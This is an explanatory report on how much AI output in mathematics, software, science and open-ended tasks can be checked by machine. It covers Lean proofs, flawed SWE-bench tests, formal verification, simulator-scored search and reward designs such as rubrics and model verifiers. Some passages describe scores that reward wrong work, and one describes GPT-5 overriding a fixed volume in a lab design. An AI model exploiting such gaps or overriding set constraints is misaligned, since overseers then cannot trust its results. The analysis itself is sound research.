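On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the largest test so far of how well machine checking handles a large number of new proofs. The company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families that each contain a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

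Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%. The full solutions make up just under 6% of all the problems attempted. They also report that 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which can be much easier to check than general proofs because a program can sometimes confirm them by direct calculation. The other four-fifths are arguments that a person or a machine has to follow from start to finish.

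Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with Lean proofs, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 22%. The gap seems to arise because the first figure is a share of families and the second a share of manuscripts. Actu Alt Plus counts 162 of 722 manuscripts whose main result Lean has checked, and 42% of 372 families is about 156. So roughly four in ten main results had a machine-checked proof at release, and more than 200 did not.

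Errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch (*'Give this paper a good review'*) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes that included proof repairs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the withdrawn papers came from a group of papers that had no Lean proofs.

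This is what one would expect if Lean catches sign errors that tired readers miss, but it is only one mistake, and a day's reading is not enough to estimate an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the results that have not been formalised, which are the majority.

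Checking these by hand is slow, and poor writing makes it slower. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. The quality of the writing and citations affects how many experts will spend a month on a proof that has no formal version, though not whether the proof is correct.

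The formalised papers have a different weakness. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. There was already reason to check. In September, OpenAI had published a Lean proof with its written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem stands, but the Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct.

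Later in October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory at the foundation of particle physics makes mathematical sense. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before OpenAI does so. In February, when OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI at first believed its answer to one of them was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians looked at it.

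### How much of a developer's day a test could decide

Software has far more automatic checks in everyday use than mathematics, but developers do a lot besides producing code that can run. *Today Was a Good Day* (Meyer et al., 2019) collected 5,971 survey responses from Microsoft developers about how they had spent their working day.

| Activity | Share of the day |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 15% |
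| Fixing bugs | 14% |
| Testing | 8% |
| Reviewing other people's code | 5% |
| Writing specifications | 4% |
| Documentation | 2% |
| Meetings and email | 25% |
| Everything else (helping colleagues, learning, planning, breaks) | about 27% |

Writing code and fixing bugs take about 29% of a developer's day, and both produce code that a test can check. Testing, writing specifications and reviewing code take another 17%. They belong in a separate group because the person doing them decides what counts as correct, and no further test can check whether that decision was good.

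So 29% is roughly a ceiling on the testable share, at least for one large company in the years before coding agents, because tests handle some code badly. A test can confirm that a button works but not that people will find it. Agents now write much of the code that developers used to type, so human hours have probably moved towards review and specification, which tests cannot decide. The testable share of human hours may therefore be falling as models get better at testable work.

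### Tests that reject good work

A test suite can reject correct code or accept code that is not good enough. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks measured the first kind of error. SWE-bench, the best-known of these benchmarks, takes real bug reports from open-source Python projects and asks a model to write a fix. The grader then runs the tests that came with the project developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that software developers had already screened for fair tests.

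In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. In 35.5% the tests required one particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the bug report didn't mention. One problem's tests call a function by a name that isn't in the report, so an otherwise correct solution fails unless the model guesses the name.

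The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that models keep failing are the most likely to have broken tests. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would still make up 16% of the 500. Another OpenAI audit found faulty tests in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI that many developers had turned to as a replacement.

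People checked these benchmarks for mismatches between the tests and the task, which is more care than most test suites get, but mismatches survived. A company that turns thousands of its old bug fixes into training problems will probably end up with more of them. Each mismatch teaches the model something false, because the tests give no credit to a correct fix and full marks to a fix that happens to copy the original developer's choices.

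### Tests that accept bad work

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The changes came from three projects, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers judged whether they would accept each change if it were a real contribution.

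Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%, and METR used that figure as the baseline for the AI-written changes to avoid counting human-level work as a failure.

With that correction, maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's score. They rejected some changes for poor code quality, but others broke something else or did not fix the problem.

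METR's sample is small, and three mature projects with demanding maintainers may not represent software in general. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor could revise in response to comments, which might have fixed many of the rejected changes. Newer models may do better as well. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a passed test as a finished job. If about half of test-passing changes fail a maintainer's review, then tests alone are enough to check perhaps 15% of a developer's day, rather than the full 29% that ends in runnable code. This estimate is crude because it combines a survey of Microsoft staff with a study of open-source projects, but I know of no way to improve it without data that nobody has collected.

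Better tests could close some of the gap. A larger test suite can catch a broken feature elsewhere in the program. Working code that the next developer will struggle to read is harder to catch with tests, because the maintainer's objection concerns changes that nobody has made yet.

### Proving a program correct

Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour. In full formal verification, someone writes a precise description of what the program must do, and a proof assistant checks a proof that the code does this for every possible input.

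The classic example of software checked by proof is seL4, the kernel, or core, of a small operating system, which controls access to the computer's memory and devices. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools that later projects could reuse. The proof scripts had roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

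The work found at least 144 defects that testing had missed. It also relied on assumptions, chiefly that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code behaved as expected. Full verification may be worth the effort for a flight computer, but it plainly was not for a shopping website, so it remained a specialty for 15 years. Mehta mentions two groups of users, engineers who check chip designs and French researchers who caught bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

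Language models are changing how much work proof takes, though unevenly. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of them and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but a proof for only 3.6%. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for the code and the proof. Success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus (a system for Rust) and 82% in Dafny.

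Models do better in Dafny than in Lean largely because Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. The model only has to supply hints, whereas in Lean it has to construct the argument. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These are short programs that come with a specification, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do on a large system.

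Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example from early 2026 in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-languages researcher, then tested the result on huge numbers of damaged and random files. He found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered, but he found one in the Lean runtime, which the program runs on, and he could crash a part of the program that nobody had verified.

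### Why the specification becomes the limiting step

If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Most programmers would notice this omission, but few would notice the equivalent one in a payroll system. Even the theorem about zlib, taken alone, would hold for a compressor that left every file unchanged.

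The records of seL4 make it possible to work out when this starts to dominate. The project's abstract specification took about 4 person-months to write, and the proof took 11 person-years, or 132 person-months. Let $S$ be the time to write the specification, $P$ the time to write the proof by hand, and $k$ the factor by which automation cuts the proof. The total is

$$T(k) = S + \frac{P}{k}$$

| Proof becomes cheaper by a factor of | Proof, person-months | Total, person-months | Specification's share |
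|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (by hand) | 132 | 136 | 3% |
| 10 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 23% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 97% |

For seL4, writing the specification was a tiny part of the work. If proofs took a hundredth of the effort, it would be three-quarters of the work, and a further tenfold reduction in proof effort would save only about a month. The calculation leaves out the effort of writing the code, and its weak point is the assumption that the specification effort $S$ stays fixed.

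Cheap proofs help somewhat with getting specifications right. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification, roughly half of them connected with bugs, because a proof attempt fails wherever the program and the specification disagree. When an attempt costs a few dollars, a developer can find such disagreements in an afternoon. But a proof won't reveal an error that the program and the specification share, as when one model writes both from the same misunderstanding of the request.

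Models can also draft the specifications, and VERINA's 51.0% is surely out of date by now. But someone then has to judge whether the draft captures the intention, with no higher specification to compare it with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that models' advantage at checking work does not extend to writing the check, which gives some reason to doubt that this part will become easier as quickly as writing proofs has.

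A good deal of software avoids the problem because it already has a specification. A translation of an old program into a safer language must behave like the original, and a faster version of a database query must return the same answers. Training can reward a model for proof or exhaustive comparison on such tasks without anyone writing down what the program is for. These tasks look like the best source of new training material that a verifier can grade reliably, although somebody has already settled the hard questions in them.

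Most new software has no such reference. The French benefits program comes closer than most, because a published law sets how much each family should receive. Even there, someone had to decide what the law's wording means for a child who splits the week between two homes, and a proof assistant will certify the program whichever interpretation they chose.

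## How much of natural science can be checked by simulation or automated experiment?

To check a claim in natural science, a program needs a formula, a simulator, recorded data or a mostly automated laboratory that covers the relevant part of the physical world. Language models have used scores from all four to improve on published results, but some of these scores are much more trustworthy than others, and many scientific questions have no score.

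### What can supply a score

Exact calculation is the most dependable way to check a result. Mathematicians have long wanted to know how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve, the Google system behind Wei's hexagon example, fitted 593 in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). To check the arrangement, a program only has to confirm that each sphere touches the central one and, if the spheres have radius 1, that the centres of each of the 175,528 pairs are at least 2 apart.

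Chemists cannot exactly solve the equations for the electrons in most molecules, so they rely on simulators that solve approximate versions. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a run in which AI agents searched through molecules and evaluated each one with PySCF, a quantum-chemistry program. A good result means that the molecule does well under the approximation.

Recorded data can score a forecast if the forecaster has not seen the outcome. Each week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions from dozens of teams and scores the ranges they give. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true number $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the standard score, where lower is better, is

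$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Suppose a team is 80% sure that a state will have 100 to 200 admissions, and there are 230. Its score is 100 for the width plus 10 × 30 for the miss, or 400. A wider forecast of 80 to 240 would have scored 160. If there had been 150 admissions, the narrower range would have had the better, lower score, 100 against 160. The CDC's measure, the Weighted Interval Score, combines many such ranges.

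An automated laboratory can score a physical product. For example, robots can mix the ingredients for a fluorescent protein, and an instrument can measure how brightly the mixture glows.

Researchers can settle some questions only by following people over time. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors certain drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are easy to count on a recording. A large American trial in the late 1980s found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. A model rewarded for reducing irregular heartbeats would have recommended both drugs.

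### Searching with a score

To use AlphaEvolve, a person writes a function that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numerical scores. The system shows a language model some earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, stores it with its score and repeats the process. It can discard weak candidates after a small test that takes little compute, and run the more demanding test only on the rest.

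Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method since 1969 had needed 49.

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, applied a similar idea to data analysis in natural science. Their system, ERA, which also comes from Google, works on what they call scorable tasks, where the aim is a program that maximises a measure of quality. It keeps every program it has written and builds next on the one with the highest priority:

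$$\text{priority}(u) = \text{rank}(u) + c\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

Here $\text{rank}(u)$ reflects how program $u$'s score compares with the others', $|T|$ is the number of programs so far, $V(u)$ counts how often the search has visited $u$ or its descendants, $N$ is the sum of those counts over all programs, and $c$ is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1. The second term favours rarely visited programs, so the search can return to an old idea when the current one stops improving.

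Aygün and colleagues compared 128 steps of this search with the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five language models on two tasks. The search did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although some of the differences were within the normal variation between runs. This suggests that a score is more useful for guiding a search than for choosing among independent attempts.

One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories, removing differences caused by the laboratories without erasing real biological ones. ERA wrote 87 methods, and 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. Aygün and colleagues tuned the methods on a separate dataset and tested them on 1.7 million other cells, so the result isn't just over-fitting to the test data. The best method scored 14% higher overall than the best published one, partly because it combined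 two existing techniques.

In forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, ERA's model had an average error score of 26 over the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast. This was a retrospective test, which is easier than forecasting live because the designers already know how the season went. Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 strategies beat the CDC's combined forecast, but that comparison covers only three weekly forecast dates. They tried dozens of strategies, so some of the 14 may have done so by luck.

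### What lies outside these systems' reach

Both Google teams describe limits to their methods. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. They add that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes. For instance, a program can forecast hospital admissions very well without showing whether closing schools would reduce them.

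The 2026 successors have a wider range of applications but still depend on an evaluator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%, and found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. These are the company's own figures, and most of the improvements are to the tools scientists use. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent also decides how to conduct the search, which AlphaEvolve's designers had fixed in advance, but a verifier still scores the results. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that such systems can do science only in domains that have evaluators.

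Building the evaluator can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. This is the problem of writing specifications again, and it arose even in mathematics, where evaluators are easiest to write.

### When the simulator is wrong

A search against a simulator finds candidates that score well, some because they are good and others because the simulator is wrong about them. Suppose the score $s$ is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, and both are normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is then

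$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

If quality and error vary equally, a candidate's expected true quality is half its score. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best-scoring of 100 candidates will have an average score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The longer search still finds a better candidate, but the score overstates its quality by 2.7 instead of 1.8. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed. If a few candidates have enormous errors, a long search will tend to find them, and the true quality of the top-scoring candidate can fall.

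In 2018 OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robot hand. The program made a median of 50 turns in a row in the simulator, the most the test allowed, but only 13 on the real hand. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the simulator's friction, masses and other properties so that the program could not rely on any one wrong value. A version trained without this variation made a median of zero turns on the real hand.

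The gap between simulated and real results can also be negligible. Google used a simulator of its data centres to score rules for assigning jobs to machines, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule. After Google deployed it, measurements across its machines confirmed the simulated gain, which averaged 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The simulator replayed records of real jobs, and the rule only ranked machines that another program had already approved, so AlphaEvolve had few opportunities to exploit an error in the simulator.

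Setting up a simulation correctly also takes skill, though language models are becoming good at it. In *AutoDFT* (2026), AI agents ran a standard kind of quantum calculation for materials. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 76.5% of tasks when they followed their initial plan without revising it, and on 91.2% when they could monitor the calculation and repair it. Models may therefore make simulation available in fields where few people know how to do it, but they won't make the underlying physics more accurate.

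### Learned simulators

Some simulators are neural networks. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for the prediction. A developer could reward a model for proposing sequences that AlphaFold is confident about. The score would come from patterns that AlphaFold learned from known proteins, even though the check would look mechanical because the same sequence always gets roughly the same score. Optimising against it therefore carries the same risk of over-optimisation as optimising against a reward model.

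Dauparas and colleagues (2022) examined proteins that researchers had designed by optimising AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold had rated the proteins highly, but many did not dissolve properly when bacteria produced them. Choosing the sequences with a different network rescued many of the designs.

Used this way, a learned simulator is in effect a reward model trained on physical measurements or calculations instead of human preferences. Improving the network therefore improves the reward, which is not true of a proof checker. Researchers can also test the network against reality. Some networks imitate quantum-chemistry calculations but run far faster, and AlphaEvolve reportedly made such networks about four times as fast. A chemist can screen millions of molecules with such a network, then run the slower calculation on the best few hundred. This second check catches the network's mistakes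 about those few hundred, but it does not recover good molecules that the network wrongly rejected.

### Automated laboratories

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate an idea without physical experiments. OpenAI worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to connect GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, and asked the model for cheaper recipes for making a protein outside living cells.

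Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts in recipes for making a protein. Robots mixed each recipe in four tiny wells and normally left it for 20 hours before an instrument measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. After six rounds in six months, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, with a 27% higher yield.

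The result is impressive, but the study cannot show how much of it was due to GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every recipe. From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had internet access and a copy of the paper describing the record-holding recipe. Costs fell sharply in that round. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimisation program choosing recipes under the same conditions.

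The robots' plates also differed from the setup behind the headline figures, which come from reactions that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The tubes let in more oxygen than the plates. Among the six finalists, the recipe with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in the smallest plates, 0.29 grams per litre. The recipe with the highest yield in those plates, 0.78 grams per litre, had the second-highest cost in tubes. Six finalists are too few to show how well results in plates predict results in tubes in general, but the difference shows that one physical experiment can be an imperfect simulation of another.

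Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the program that screened its designs had no rule against this. Smith and colleagues also had another language model grade many of the designs before choosing which to run. Some high-graded and some low-graded designs produced good recipes, so the grades were not a clear substitute for the experiment.

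An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that their robotic laboratory at Berkeley had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic materials it attempted, with software identifying each product from X-ray measurements. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Part of the problem was that the software's identifications were unreliable. The simulations used to choose the targets also assumed neatly ordered atoms, while many of the real products were probably known materials with the atoms mixed up.

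### Checks per day and cost per check

The table compares four kinds of check. The running times and the ingredient cost come from the studies above, except for the five seconds in the first row, which stands for tests that Novikov and colleagues say may take "only seconds". Computing costs are based on an assumed price of 5 cents per processor core per hour and, for the chemistry row, an assumed 16-core machine.

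| Check | Wait for a result | Checks per day | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program test | 5 seconds | about 17,000 on one core | less than 0.01 cents |
| One timed AlphaEvolve search on a mathematics problem | 1,000 seconds | 86 on one core | about 1.4 cents |
| Quantum-chemistry simulation | 6.5 minutes (median) | about 170, two at a time | about 9 cents |
| Protein recipe in the robotic laboratory | 20 hours | about 200 | about 13 cents for ingredients |

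The laboratory figure leaves out plates, instruments and staff, so the true cost is certainly higher. Even so, price per check isn't the clearest difference. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, which would cost $5 at the same rate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's total computing time for checks is proportional to the number of calls to the language model, so checks that need a lot of computing limit how widely it can search.

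Delay matters more. The laboratory ran many experiments in parallel but gave GPT-5 only six rounds of feedback in six months, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds. At 200 recipes a day, the laboratory would need more than 70 years to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. More laboratories would shorten this, but each one needs its own robots, whereas an AI developer can rent more processors.

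Finding one good recipe takes far fewer checks than training a model, and AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from a language model. Smith and colleagues argue that their laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, but they do not report training GPT-5 on the results. The model received them only as information for designing the next round. For now, automated laboratories look better suited to searching for solutions than to supplying most of a model's training.

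### The share of science that a program can score

Neither Google team estimates how much of science its method could cover. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink made a count for jobs, but nobody appears to have published a similar one for research. The share can't be estimated from the teams' examples, because researchers chose problems that could be scored.

The examples show that scorable work exists well beyond mathematics, and that how much of it there is depends partly on the effort people put into creating scores. ERA could work on hospital admissions because the CDC had organised a forecasting competition, and on single cells because biologists had assembled six datasets and agreed on 13 measures. More competitions of this kind would open more of science to automated search.

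But in nearly every case the score applies to a product, such as a program or a recipe, and not to an explanation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on machine learning in physics, points out that there is no clear metric for what scientific discovery is. For example, in the last round of GPT-5's protein recipes, those containing spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5's explanation was that spermidine stabilises the machinery that builds proteins. The laboratory measured the yields but did not test this explanation, which would require a different set of experiments.

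## Can work without a checkable answer be given one?

COVID-19 forecasts became scorable because the CDC organised a competition around them. Researchers have also looked for ways to score open-ended tasks that have no single right answer, such as advice, essays and medical consultations. Most attempts use one of six methods. Each produces a reward that a training program can use, but a person or a model still has to make a judgment at some step. The methods differ mainly in which step that is.

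### Comparing with a reference answer

Many questions have an agreed answer, but a script cannot compare responses with it because it is a phrase or a paragraph. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, studied Chinese exam questions and found that rules could check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from a wider range of subjects. So they replaced the rules with a model verifier for every question. The verifier is a language model that receives the question, the last step of the response and an expert's reference answer, and replies yes or no. The reward can be either this verdict or the probability the verifier assigns to it, which makes a doubtful match count for less.

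Because a large verifier takes a lot of compute to run, Su and colleagues trained a small one, with 7 billion parameters, on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times its size, Qwen2.5-72B. They then used it to train another 7-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 58.5% with rule-based rewards and to 63.0% with the small verifier. On college questions in dozens of subjects, it rose from 15.0% to 26.3% with the rules and to 28.1% with the verifier. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the model verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rules. The rule was crude, giving credit whenever the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response, and accuracy might not have fallen with a better one.

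Qwen2.5-72B also marked the final tests, so any quirk the small verifier had copied from it would count as correct there too. Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was above 0.86, but two models can share a mistake. The version published in July 2026 also reports high agreement with human evaluators.

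Here the model only judges whether two answers mean the same thing. An expert has already decided the right answer, so the method works in more subjects but not on tasks without an agreed answer. General-Reasoner, a 2025 system trained on questions from physics, finance and policy, has the same limit. So does *RLPR* (2025), which drops the verifier and rewards the model according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer.

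### Choosing between two responses

A machine can check the answer to a multiple-choice question in any subject. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, took about 20,000 open-ended prompts from datasets in which people or models had already marked one of two responses as better. They shuffled each pair, asked the model to reason about which was better, and checked its choice with a script.

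They compared the result with ordinary RLHF on the average of seven benchmarks of writing, chat and instruction-following. The method beat RLHF by 3.29 and 2.30 points on two reasoning models, but by only 0.50 on a model without built-in reasoning. Two of the seven benchmarks account for nearly three-quarters of the 3.29-point gain. The preference data alone does not explain that gain, because training the first model directly to favour the preferred responses raised its average only from 32.7 to 33.8, compared with 40.8 for the new method.

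The check is mechanical, but the answer key records somebody's preference. The method also needed a reward model, because responses became very short when Zhang and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions alone. They added a small amount of RLHF to keep the length up. Model judges graded much of the final test.

### Extracting points from a reference text

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, start from a complete model response to each prompt. Before training, a language model lists the key points that a response must cover and picks out short keywords for each. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, no model does any judging. A script finds the keywords and scores how well their order matches the reference:

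$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of key points, $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ list the keywords for point $m$ in the order they occur in the reference and the response, respectively, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in the same order in both lists. Dividing by the length of the longer list stops a model from raising its score by repeating keywords.

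Suppose a reference text on a lease makes the point that the tenant must give written notice and wait thirty days before she terminates, and the keywords are "written notice", "thirty days" and "terminate". A response that says she can terminate if she gives written notice and waits thirty days is correct but scores 2/3 because its keywords are in a different order. A response that says she need not give written notice or wait thirty days before she terminates is wrong but scores 1. Jiang and colleagues reduce the first problem by using three references and taking the best match for each point, but this doesn't address the second.

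The method still did well on five open-ended benchmarks, raising a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 9.6 to 31.1, compared with 28.8 using a strong reward model and 28.3 using a model judge with a rubric. Training the model to imitate ten times as many reference responses reached 30.5, so the advantage over plain imitation is small. The rewards added only 0.71% to the computation required. The check is mechanical verification by this report's definition, but a model wrote the specification and the references, and model judges graded most of the benchmarks.

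### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, and a model judge decides whether a response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually with seven or eight criteria. The simplest reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

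where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response recommending 780 units would still meet the criteria for using the formula (1.0) and the patient's data (0.7), so it would score 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, despite the dangerous dose. In Gunjal and colleagues' other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. That version did better, perhaps because a judge can let one serious error outweigh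 several small merits.

The clearest comparison uses HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that physicians have supplied with rubrics.

| Source of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
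| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the gain came from the reference answers. A rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than a plain comparison with the reference, too little to support Gunjal and colleagues' description of the difference as significant. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main HealthBench tests, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly. A multiple-choice science exam with a fixed answer key avoids this problem, but the relative gain there was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

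Later work mostly combines rubrics with mechanical checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones worked better together than either did alone. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the released model of that name, describes a similar split. A verifier handles the checkable tasks, and a judge model compares responses to the others with a fixed reference. The developers found that the judge sometimes preferred the right response for bad reasons, so they trained it with a second model that penalised faulty reasoning. This raised scores by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

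### Waiting for the answer

A prediction that a company will win a lawsuit can't be checked until the verdict. A model can still give a probability $p$ now and be rewarded once the outcome $o$ is known, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where lower is better. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while one who claims certainty has 0.20. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

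The outcome of a forecast event is as objective as a test result. But it may take months to arrive, and it is a noisy reward, because a good forecast of 80% looks wrong one time in five. Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, if the model has not already read what happened. ERA's search used recorded hospital admissions, but it improved a forecasting program, not the language model that wrote the program.

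Choosing the question takes judgment, because a question like "Is this a strong case?" has no clear answer, while "Will the case settle by June?" does. Someone also has to rule on unclear outcomes, such as a partial settlement.

### Rebuilding something that exists

A developer can use existing software as a specification by hiding its source code, asking the model to write a program that does the same thing, and comparing the two programs' outputs on many inputs. A machine can do the comparison, and new inputs take almost no effort to produce. But as with bug fixes, the original's arbitrary choices count as correct, as do its bugs, so a better program can score worse.

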